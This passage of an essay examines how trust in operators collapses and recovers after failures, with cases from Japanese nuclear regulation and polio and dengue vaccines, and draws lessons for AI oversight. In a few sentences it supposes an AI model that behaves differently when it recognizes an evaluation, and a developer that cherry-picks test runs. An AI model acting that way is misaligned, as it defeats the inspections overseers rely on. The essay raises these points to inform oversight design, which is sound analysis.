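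Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) reported that people's trust in authorities predicted how risky they thought a hazard was only when they felt they knew little about it. Their study had 90 students and 25 hazards. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated it with 1,070 participants and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the original finding. This weakens the assumption that people rely on trust because they feel ignorant, and that educating them about AI would make them rely less on trust. The replication did not test the asymmetry principle, which could be true either way.

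Pauer and colleagues suggest that people may instead fall back on trust when they feel too little personal control over a risk. Their evidence comes from analyses they had not specified in advance, so the idea needs further testing. If it is right, it might help explain why Slovic's students thought so highly of the citizens' board, which would have given local people some control over the plant without teaching them nuclear physics.

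### Why a steep fall can be rational

A simple calculation shows that trust can collapse after one failure even if nobody is biased. Psychologists often explain the asymmetry by saying that people generally give too much weight to bad news, but Slovic did not blame public ignorance or irrationality for conflicts over risk.

Suppose the public thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a plant's operator is sound and a 10 percent chance that it is careless. In any year, a sound operator has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious failure and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. The plant then has a serious failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator is sound is now:

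(0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.0009 / 0.0059 ≈ 0.15

A single failure has cut the public's confidence from 90 to about 15 percent. That drop is the correct response to the evidence, because careless operators, though rare, account for most failures.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. A failure is 50 times more likely under a careless operator than under a sound one, so it divides the odds that the operator is sound by 50, from 9 to 1 down to 0.18 to 1. A year without failure is almost as likely under a careless operator (95 percent) as under a sound one (99.9 percent), so it multiplies the odds by 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. After ten failure-free years the public should be 23 percent confident that the operator is sound, and getting back to 90 percent takes about 78 such years in total. So it was reasonable for Slovic's students to be unimpressed by one year without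 problems.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and changing one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Confidence before the failure | Confidence after it | Failure-free years needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 15% | 78 |
| The public starts out more confident | 99% | 66% | 78 |
| The public starts out undecided | 50% | 2% | 78 |
| Careless operators fail in only 0.5% of years | 90% | 64% | about 400 |
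| Reforms after the failure have a 50% chance of making a careless operator sound | 90% | 58% | 38 |

The second and third cases show that people can draw the same lesson from a failure and still disagree widely afterward, so lasting disagreement after an accident is not by itself a sign of bias. In the fourth case the failure is weaker evidence of carelessness, so trust falls less. But failure-free years are also weaker evidence of soundness, so trust takes centuries to recover. If a system would fail very rarely whether or not it was sound, waiting to see if it fails is not a practical way to find out if it is sound.

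The original example also assumes that the operator never changes, so reform makes a large difference. If the owners replace the managers or the regulator rewrites the rules, some of the old record no longer applies. The public must then judge whether the reforms are real, and may reasonably think the chance is lower than the 50 percent in the table.

It also assumes that every serious failure becomes public. If careless operators can hide some of theirs, a quiet year is even weaker evidence. Finally, it assumes that people learn only whether there has been a failure, though they could learn much more from inspections. Suppose a sound operator passes a thorough inspection 95 percent of the time and a careless one passes 20 percent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the operator is sound by 4.75, so three independent passes would raise confidence from 15 to 95 percent, which is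 more than 78 quiet years could do. Inspections of AI may be less informative than this, because a model that recognizes it is being evaluated may behave differently during the test.

Finally, the example counts only years. A widely used AI model does far more work in a year than one nuclear plant, so evidence about it could build up faster, at least until its developer replaces it.

Trust seems to hold up better when people see many failures alongside many successes. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each robot failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, but when robots were 90 percent reliable, total losses of trust were only 13 percent of total gains. Gains exceeded losses even at 30 percent reliability, where seven failures weighted at 1.5 should outweigh three successes, so other features of the simulation must have contributed a good deal.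 Still, the result suggests that a minor failure in a tool people use every day need not damage trust as much as a reactor accident.

In practice, people also hear about failures from one another, and the first scandal sends journalists looking for the next. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models this process mathematically. In each period, a person's trust depends on what their contacts think, their own initial disposition, and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy depends in turn on past controversy and on trust. Whether a society recovers from a shock depends on ρ, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows from one period to the next in the long run. The disturbance dies away if ρ is below 1 and keeps growing if ρ is above 1.

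In this model, ρ depends on how strongly people and events influence one another and how long the memory of controversy lasts, not on the initial level of trust. A society can therefore be fragile despite high trust, or stable despite low trust. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet estimated the model's parameters for a real public. Lai and colleagues also stress that stability does not measure fairness or legitimacy. A public that soon forgot every failure would count as stable but would judge poorly whom to trust.

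### From one AI to the others

A failure can also reduce trust in operators who had nothing to do with it, as when a scare over a dengue vaccine in the Philippines damaged confidence in other vaccines. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalize from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. They call this algorithmic transference.

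One of the studies used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 based on a faulty calculation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge also did not predict how much they generalized from the Arkansas error, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

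Longoni and colleagues think the explanation is that people see algorithms as much alike. When they told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common, the difference between algorithms and people almost vanished. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that information, so this is good evidence for their explanation. The effect may be harder to remove in practice, because participants had no reason to doubt what they were told, whereas people will have reason to doubt a company that says its model is different after a rival's accident.

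The effect also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. The expected chance of error fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the figure for a person working alone. But participants knew only that a person would be in charge, not whether that person had the time or ability to catch mistakes, so a nominal overseer might reassure the public as much as a competent one.

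The differences are moderate, and the studies compared an algorithm that had failed with a person who had failed, rather than with an algorithm that had not. They show that people trusted algorithms less than humans after a failure, but not how much the failure itself reduced trust. The consequences could still be serious for people who need public services. Parents read about mistakes made in another state by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about the algorithm were less inclined to apply for family benefits that an algorithm would calculate than the others were to apply to a human official.

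Later experiments give this finding only partial support. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, told 720 people about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind on work. Participants thought worse of the assistant and of chatbot or human assistants in general, and the effect on general opinion did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct harmed the reputation of AIs in general, but a human's misconduct did not affect the reputation of humans in general.

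The double standard appeared only when the comparison group was the whole human race, which participants belonged to and knew to be varied. For professions, the first experiment is the better guide, and it fits Eiser and White's finding that one doctor's error lowered trust in doctors generally, but lowered trust in that doctor more. Manoli and colleagues also measured moral judgments rather than trust, so their results don't directly contradict those of Longoni and colleagues. An AI's failure will probably damage the reputation of other AIs, but it is much less certain that the damage will always spread further than it would among human professionals.

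Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a technician perform a simulated ultrasound scan, sometimes making an error and then correcting it with guidance from an AI. Errors lowered trust in the technician but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI, and no significant effect on trust in the two as a team. Earlier data on academic advising showed the same pattern. In these experiments the human failed and the AI helped, so they don't show what happens when an AI fails under human supervision. They do suggest that people can assign blame quite precisely when they can see who made the mistake, though outsiders can rarely see that clearly into an AI company.

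The kind of mistake an AI makes can affect trust more than how much harm the mistake does. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed parents and expectant parents real failures by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat and advice about brands of baby food are both useless, but the first mistake is understandable and the second is bizarre. Participants had less confidence in the chatbot after either kind of error, but after the bizarre kind, belief in its performance fell 80 percent further and trust fell 75 percent further. They were also less willing to keep using it, even though most of its answers were very helpful.

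A human adviser who confused car seats with baby food would probably be incompetent at much else. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, whose abilities do not follow the human pattern. In the earlier calculation, this means people are using the wrong failure rates. This can also make them too trusting, because an AI that succeeds at something humans find hard may still fail at something they find easy. So although a steep fall in trust can be rational, a particular fall may be too large or too small for the evidence.

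Whether people are right to generalize from one AI to another depends on what the systems have in common. State benefit algorithms from different contractors may share almost nothing, as Longoni and colleagues point out. Leading AI models have more in common because their developers use similar training methods. If one company's model turned out to be misaligned in a way that its tests had missed, it would be reasonable to lose some confidence in rival models that had passed similar tests. Because a careful developer cannot fully protect its reputation by its own conduct, it has a commercial reason to want checks that apply to its competitors too.

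## Nuclear power: accidents, a rebuilt regulator and local consent

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot tell for themselves whether it is safe. Safety depends on, for example, how hard the ground beneath the reactor could shake and whether the cooling would still work afterward, which only specialists with the plant's records can estimate. Residents therefore rely on other people. In Japan, the operator submits its calculations to a national regulator, the host prefecture consults its own experts, and the governor and assembly decide whether to consent.

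The later steps in this process rely heavily on the earlier ones. Niigata, a prefecture on the Sea of Japan, had a technical committee examine 22 safety questions about Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. According to Niigata Prefecture's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の再稼働問題について*, the committee found no particular problem on 18 of them. On the other four, including the operator's fitness to run the plant, it concluded only that it did not reject the national regulator's judgment.

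### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but public support fell. In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in July 1977, and 46 percent did in April 1979. The polls were nearly two years apart, so the accident may not account for the whole drop. Approval fell to 34 percent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, although that reactor was in the Soviet Union and of a type American utilities did not use.

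As Japan went on building reactors, its officials came to believe that a severe accident could not happen there. The government now calls this belief a "myth of safety," and the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* acknowledges that such thinking ends the search for further improvements. The belief also shaped what the public heard. Camacho (2026), in *As wars throttle gas, Japan is embracing nuclear*, describes how the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) sponsored pro-nuclear poster contests for children. In 1991 the town of Futaba, next to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, put up a sign over its main street with a sixth grader's slogan about nuclear power and a bright future.

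On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 meters high into the coast at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, some 7 meters higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. Three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and some areas are still uninhabitable (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*). Only about 100 of Futaba's 7,000 residents have gone back.

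An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the direct causes had been foreseeable, according to DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). TEPCO had said that nobody could have foreseen them. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's response that the company and the regulators had had several chances to act but had deliberately put off decisions or made ones "convenient for themselves." Regulators had also let operators apply some rules voluntarily.

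Such a regulator has undergone regulatory capture, meaning it has come to serve the industry it oversees. Capture was likely in Japan because one ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed ingrained conventions of Japanese culture. That explanation is less useful, since a legislature can far more easily separate two agencies than change a culture.

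Residents who trusted the old regulator before 2011 were being reasonable by ordinary standards of evidence. Plants had operated for decades without a catastrophe, and every plant had official approval. But the people who gave that approval had a stake in the result, and decades without a catastrophe were little evidence about the risk from a tsunami that might arrive once in several centuries.

### A regulator that can refuse

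Japan's 54 reactors had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity, but within 14 months of the Fukushima accident none was generating any. In 2012 the Diet created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) under the environment ministry, separate from the officials who promote nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power, terrorist attacks and the containment of accidents. Every operator had to apply for a new review before restarting a reactor. The NRA can also order companies to hand over information, and they may not lawfully refuse its inspections.

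The NRA has used these powers against TEPCO, the company with most to gain from leniency. In December 2017 it cleared two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, Units 6 and 7 (American Nuclear Society, *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*, 2025). After security failures at the plant came to light in 2021, the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban in December 2023. Six months later, the governor of Niigata told the national government that these and many other lapses had badly damaged residents' trust in TEPCO (Hanazumi, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における安全対策の徹底及び実効性のある原子力防災対策の構築等に関する要望*, 2024). Unit 7 is still idle. In November 2026 TEPCO delayed its restart by more than another year because work on a required anti-terrorism facility was behind schedule (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*,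 2026).

Toyoshi Fuketa, a former chair of the NRA, told Camacho that the regulator's independence is the most important difference between Japan before the accident and Japan now. Regulators can also lose their independence. Camacho reports that in the United States, President Trump has fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy.

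### Consent at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

After the NRA approves a restart, the operator by custom also waits for the host prefecture and municipalities to agree, though no statute requires it. Local leaders usually do agree, partly because the plants bring jobs and tax revenue. Consent was much harder to get in Niigata. In 2016 voters there unexpectedly elected Ryuichi Yoneyama, an opponent of restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, over a candidate backed by the ruling party, as Julian Ryall reported for the broadcaster DW at the time. The prefecture consented almost eight years after the NRA's first clearance.

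The national government tried to shorten the wait. From November 2024 to February 2025 it advertised in newspapers, on television and radio, online and on buses. It also held briefings in 28 Niigata municipalities. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *新潟県内における広報事業の効果についての調査結果* (2025) reports a total attendance of 562, about 20 people per municipality.

In September 2025 the prefecture mailed residents a survey. Nagaoka City's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所について* (2025) gives the prefecture-wide results. Sixty percent said the conditions for restarting the plant were not in place, 37 percent said they were, and 69 percent were worried about TEPCO running it. The prefecture then ran an online survey of people living within 30 kilometers of the plant. The Japan Times (2025) reported that 61 percent of them thought the conditions had not been met and 39 percent thought they had. Those respondents had signed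 up with a survey company and so may not be typical, but their answers closely match the mailed survey, which suggests the result is sound.

News reports gave a more favorable figure. For example, Adnkronos' *Niigata Governor Tolerates Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant* (2025) described 50 percent of residents as positive about the restart and 47 percent as negative. These numbers probably come from a question in the mailed survey about whether the plant should stay closed "whatever measures are taken." Half of the respondents disagreed and 48 percent agreed. But someone who disagrees may still want substantial measures taken before the plant starts. The two sets of answers are consistent if many residents were open to a restart in principle but did not think TEPCO had yet earned it.

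The village of Kariwa, which hosts the plant, was the only municipality where a majority thought the conditions for a restart had been met, according to Adnkronos' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025). Kariwa's residents may know the plant better, but they also gain more from it. The tax on nuclear fuel goes to the prefecture and the two host municipalities, while towns slightly farther away share the danger but get none of it.

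Hanazumi toured the plant in November 2025 and said he would judge by what he "saw and sensed," according to Energy Connects' *Japan's Biggest Nuclear Plant Must Wait Longer for Restart Nod* (2025). He consented to the restart a week later. He admitted it was hard to tell when public understanding had spread far enough. In remarks published by JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, he said that the reactors had passed the NRA's review and that "vague anxieties" could not justify stopping them.

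TEPCO had meanwhile promised the prefecture about 100 billion yen over roughly ten years. World Nuclear News' *Niigata governor consents to restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors* reported that Hanazumi took this as a sign of the company's commitment to the community. *Japan: TEPCO's nuclear restart plan sparks angst* (Ryall, 2025) reported that TEPCO expects the restart to earn it around 100 billion yen a year, so the promise amounts to about a tenth of the proceeds. The money may be fair payment for bearing a risk, but residents cannot tell from it how large the risk is.

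The prefectural assembly endorsed the decision on December 22, 2025, by passing a small supplementary budget with an attached resolution that kept Hanazumi in office. He had indicated he would resign if he lost, according to Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025). Members who supported the governor but doubted TEPCO therefore could not vote for one and against the other. Carrier Management (2025) reported that one opponent called the result "a political settlement" that ignored residents' will.

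A defender of the vote can reply that elected representatives are entitled to decide against a majority in a survey, because they know more about the alternatives and voters can remove them later. That seems right, and the vote gave the restart an authorization that neither TEPCO nor the NRA could have supplied. But it is poor evidence that the people living around the plant accepted the restart, since most of them had just said it was premature.

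TEPCO began restarting Unit 6 in January 2026. An alarm stopped the process within hours, and the company resumed on February 9 after finding no danger, according to Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The reactor entered commercial operation in April.

### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Two weeks after the Niigata vote, residents had a new reason to question how far they could rely on the NRA's approval. On January 5, 2026, another company, Chubu Electric Power, announced that it had used improper earthquake data in its application to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. The plant is on the Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake.

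The data determined the strongest shaking that the reactors would have to withstand. Chubu had told the NRA that it would calculate 20 possible ground motions under different conditions and use the one closest to their average. Nuclear Engineering International reported, after the NRA had investigated, that Chubu cheated in two ways. Until about 2018, the company produced many sets of 20 and submitted the set it preferred. Later it picked the ground motion it wanted and then chose 19 others that made that one look average. Chubu had a contractor select from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

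A reviewer would find this hard to spot. Suppose a company runs 1,000 simulations and picks a ground motion weaker than 950 of them. It then adds ten of the 50 or so weaker ones and nine slightly stronger ones, which puts its choice in the middle of the set. All 20 results are genuine outputs of the simulation, so the reviewer would have to see the other 980 to discover that anything was wrong.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) learned of Chubu Electric's fraud from a tip, not from reviewing the company's application to restart its Hamaoka reactors. People inside Chubu had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In 2023 the NRA judged the company's figure for the maximum earthquake shaking "generally appropriate." The tip came in February 2025 and prompted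 the NRA to investigate. Newsday reported that the regulator has described the source as a whistleblower. The NRA demanded documents and began hearings in May. Chubu then rewrote data in 69 of the 225 sets under investigation, which led the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, to suspect a cover-up. The company admitted the fraud to the NRA in December, and the NRA suspended its review.

A committee of outside lawyers later found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The falsification had begun by about 2012 and went on for some 13 years before anyone outside acted. The committee traced it partly to pressure from senior managers, who were impatient with delays to the restart.

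Detection therefore depended first on someone who knew what had happened and told the regulator, and only then on the regulator's legal powers. This fits the calculation in which a regulator's approval adds no evidence if the regulator reads only the developer's file. An AI developer that chose which test runs to submit could mislead a regulator in the same way. The NRA does sometimes catch tampering by itself. The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020) reported that the NRA found 80 alterations and deletions in the Tsuruga plant's geological documents. A regulator can often compare altered records with earlier versions, but it has nothing in the file to compare when a company never submits the results.

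Chubu admitted the Hamaoka fraud to the NRA in the same month that Niigata's assembly voted, and the public learned of it only in January. The fraud was not evidence that TEPCO had falsified anything at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but it was relevant to how far people could rely on an NRA review, which the governor had cited as a main reason for consenting. Assembly members would have had good reason to want to know about it.

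It counts in the system's favor that the fraud came out before either reactor restarted. In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations and the company withdrew its applications.

### Did people come to trust the operators?

Support for restarting Japan's reactors has recovered considerably. In the Asahi newspaper's yearly polls, about 30 percent of respondents favored restarts and 50 to 60 percent opposed them from 2013 until 2022, when support rose to 38 percent and opposition fell to 47 percent. In February 2023, 51 percent were in favor and 42 percent opposed, the first majority for restarts since the accident. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that 81 percent of the same respondents felt a heavier burden from energy costs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

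In December 2025, the news agency Jiji found 44.7 percent in favor of restarting nuclear plants and 26.1 percent opposed. Far more respondents gave no opinion than in the Asahi poll, so the lower figure does not mean that support had fallen since then. Jiji's own July 2022 poll is a better comparison, with 48.4 percent in favor and 27.9 percent opposed, according to Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025). Opinion had apparently settled after the rise in energy prices.

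A long-running national survey helps to separate trust from the desire for electricity. Each time, interviewers ask people to tick every word that they associate with nuclear power. These are some of the percentages in the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization's *原子力に関する世論調査 （2024年度） 調査結果*:

| Word ticked | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 35.4 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 26.8 |
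| Untrustworthy | 10.2 | 25.4 | 30.2 | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| Trustworthy | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Dangerous | 63.4 | 62.8 | 68.5 | 58.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

Almost nobody thought of nuclear power as trustworthy, either before the 2011 accident or now. Active distrust rose for years after the accident, then fell by almost half between 2017 and 2021, but support in the Asahi polls stayed near 30 percent during that fall. The share of respondents who ticked "necessary" to describe nuclear power jumped in 2022, and majority support followed within months. Ticking a word is a crude measure, and "nuclear power" covers more than the companies that run the plants. Even so, the timing suggests that lower distrust was not enough to change most people's minds until energy became expensive.

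The survey results from Nagaoka, a city within 30 kilometers of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, are consistent with this. Among residents who thought the conditions for a restart were in place, 98 percent agreed that it would help secure the electricity supply, but 46 percent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The worried residents were still prepared to accept a restart, though the whole group was only about 220 people in one city.

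American opinion has also followed energy prices. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 61 percent of Americans favored using nuclear energy in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Gallup has found a majority opposed only once, in 2016. There had been no new accident, but natural gas was cheap, and Gallup suggests that people then felt less need for other energy sources.

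People are more cautious when the plant would be nearby. When Gallup (2026) asked in March about building one in the respondent's own area, 45 percent were in favor and 53 percent opposed. Support has grown since 2001, when 34 percent were in favor and 63 percent opposed. In the 2026 poll, 60 percent of men were in favor, compared with 31 percent of women. Gallup did not mention jobs, tax revenue or payments in its question, which may partly explain why Americans imagining a new plant seemed warier than villagers in Kariwa who already had one.

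People can rationally accept a nuclear plant because they need the power. In the earlier calculation of when deployment is worth it, doubling the gain would lower the confidence required from 90 to about 82 percent, without any new evidence about safety. Rising support therefore does not show that operators have become more trustworthy, and support that depends on high gas prices may not last once prices fall.

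### France

Slovic argued in his 1993 paper that restoring trust might require governments to share power with the public to a degree they had rarely attempted. He also described France, which had not shared power in this way but got 73 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1991, compared with 21 percent in the United States. Both countries had seen large anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s, but the French state suppressed the protests there and gave opponents few ways to intervene in its decisions, while American critics could challenge regulators at hearings and in court.

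The French accepted nuclear power, but national surveys by Slovic and his colleagues found that they considered it about as risky as Americans did. They trusted the government and the experts who designed and ran the plants much more than Americans did. They also felt that they had little control over risks to their own health and safety, whereas Americans thought they could do more to protect themselves.

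France is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people accept a dangerous technology only if they take part in decisions about it. But the comparison cannot show that trust alone made the difference. Slovic and colleagues found in their fuller report, *Nuclear Power and the Public* (2000), that the French also saw a greater need for nuclear power and more economic benefit from it. Some of the acceptance may also have been resignation, since people who believe they have no control over a risk may find it easier to trust those who do, much as Pauer and colleagues suggested.

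France had sociological legitimacy. The surveys do not show whether the state had the right to impose the risk, or whether its experts deserved such trust. A country that relies on its experts this way has fewer people looking for their mistakes. It gets cheap electricity with little conflict if the experts are good, but if the industry captures them, as it did Japan's regulators, the public may find out only from an accident.

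### How Japan's system meets the five conditions

Japan's system is now strongest in its power to stop a deployment. The NRA kept Kashiwazaki-Kariwa idle for more than two years after clearing it, and the prefecture withheld its consent for longer. The governor and assembly answer directly to voters, unlike the NRA's experts. The weakness is that custom makes operators wait for a prefecture's consent before a restart but gives the prefecture no clear right to withdraw it later.

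The regulator is also much more independent than it was before 2011. The NRA has no duty to promote nuclear power, and it has delayed projects the government badly wanted. Local politicians are less impartial because their communities depend on the plant's jobs and revenue, so their consent is better evidence of what a community is willing to accept than of whether the plant is safe.

The NRA's score on access is mixed because the law lets it see almost anything it asks for, but at Hamaoka it did not know what to ask for until an insider told it. Random demands for a company's unsubmitted calculations would help, as would better protection for employees who report misconduct.

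The safety record is hard to judge. Reactors of broadly similar designs have run for decades around the world, a far longer record than any new AI model has. But Japan's rebuilt system has not been tested by another earthquake and tsunami like those of 2011, and TEPCO's record includes Fukushima and the security failures of 2021.

Disclosure and compensation are the weakest part. Chubu told the public about its fraud almost eleven months after the tip reached the NRA. In November 2026 it disciplined seven former executives and asked Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Such a penalty is unlikely to deter the head of a large utility. TEPCO would have unlimited liability for an accident at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and the state would help it pay.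 But Nagaoka City points out that the existing guidelines on who is owed what were written for Fukushima, and that the government has not said how it would handle another accident. Even among Nagaoka residents who thought the plant was ready to restart, about 90 percent worried that they would not receive adequate compensation.

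## Vaccines: why one failure was forgiven and another was not

Parents cannot test a child's vaccine themselves, so, like the residents of Niigata, they rely on other people, in this case the company that made it and the officials who approved it. In 1955 the American company Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine that gave people polio, yet within about two and a half years most young Americans had been vaccinated against the disease. In 2017 the drug company Sanofi Pasteur announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make the disease worse in some children. Confidence in vaccines in general then collapsed in the Philippines, although Dengvaxia had probably prevented far more illness than it caused.

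### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Nearly two million children took part in a trial that began in 1954. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it the same afternoon.

The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025) reports that the vaccine went through three layers of testing for live virus during the trial. After licensing, only the companies tested it, because the government had neither the staff nor the money to test every batch. The trial's good safety record therefore came from vaccine made under closer supervision than the vaccine children later received.

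Killing the virus reliably proved hard on an industrial scale. Formaldehyde has to reach every virus particle, and debris left after filtering can shield some of them. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia op-ed *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability* attributes the failure to a filtering problem that all five makers of the vaccine shared. Cutter had thrown away or reworked many faulty batches without telling the government how many. Those batches, like the simulations Chubu Electric left out of its Hamaoka application, were the evidence the regulator most needed.

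Nearly 400,000 children received Cutter's vaccine in the second half of April. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, the official account by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, counted 204 cases of polio linked to the vaccine, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. More than half of the cases were in relatives and other contacts of vaccinated children. Some later histories put the number of people left disabled at about 200.

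On April 27, when officials knew of only a handful of cases, the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. The next day he set up a national surveillance program, which collected reports from every state and sorted them by vaccine lot. In school clinics, two lots had a combined rate of about 152 cases per 100,000 injections, while no other lot reached 15. On May 7 the government suspended the whole vaccination program. From May 13 it released vaccine only under stricter safety standards, which came to include testing after bottling as well as before. In August, according to TIME's *Cutter Verdict*, the Public Health Service faulted both its own safety tests and Cutter's vaccine.

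Two families sued Cutter. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Companies Courts and Cutter Case* explains that Cutter's lawyers showed the jury that every manufacturer had struggled to kill the virus. The jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but had broken an implied warranty, which is a promise about a product's fitness that the law treats as part of the sale. It awarded the families $147,300. Cutter appealed, arguing that liability without fault would slow the development of new medicines. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal gave this argument little weight where a vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent, and it upheld the award. The ruling meant that a vaccine maker could be liable even if it had taken all the care that the science of the day allowed.

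### How quickly Americans came back

NORC, a survey center at the University of Chicago, added questions about the polio vaccine to a national health survey it was already planning. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports that 17 percent of parents expressed doubts or fears about the vaccine in the summer of 1955, and only about half of those seemed to lack faith in it altogether. Fear declined steadily between June and August. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the first age group in line for the vaccine, 59 percent of those interviewed before mid-July said that a child had been vaccinated or would be that year, compared with 72 percent of those interviewed later. The later interviews included more people from big cities, which may explain some of the rise.

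Parents were calm even though they had heard the news. When interviewers asked why distribution had been slow, a third of the public brought up the faulty vaccine unprompted. A third blamed somebody for the delay, but only 6 percent blamed Cutter.

By the start of 1956, ten million American children had received the polio vaccine. In a Gallup survey from January 1957, reported in the blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021), at least 73 percent of people at every level of education approved of the vaccine and no more than 2 percent disapproved. By about autumn 1957, 58 million of the 67 million Americans who were under 20 or pregnant had received at least one dose, according to figures in TIME's *Polio Decline*. The health secretary blamed the remaining gap on apathy. The Gallup data fit that explanation, since 73 percent of the people who did not plan to get vaccinated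 still thought that all young adults should.

One exception was Massachusetts, which closed its vaccination program because of the contaminated vaccine and did not reopen it, and where an epidemic that summer paralyzed 1,700 people, according to the website What It Means to Be American. Officials made the decision, so the closure is not evidence that parents there were more frightened than elsewhere. The Cutter incident may have laid the groundwork for distrust of drug companies, as *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, argues, but it kept few people away from the polio vaccine.

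### Dengvaxia

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, with four types. People who catch a second type are more likely to become severely ill than they were the first time. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection can be as dangerous as a second.

In the vaccine's trials, children vaccinated between the ages of two and five were later hospitalized with dengue somewhat more often than unvaccinated children, although the difference could have been chance. Regulators first licensed the vaccine in 2015 for people aged nine and over, for whom the trials showed no such excess. At the time, nobody could tell whether the problem in the younger children was their age or that fewer of them than of the older children had already had dengue. In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving the vaccine to children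 in schools.

By November 2017 more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. Sanofi had by then used a new blood test to identify which trial participants had been infected with dengue before vaccination. It announced that the vaccine protected those children well but raised the risk of severe dengue in the others.

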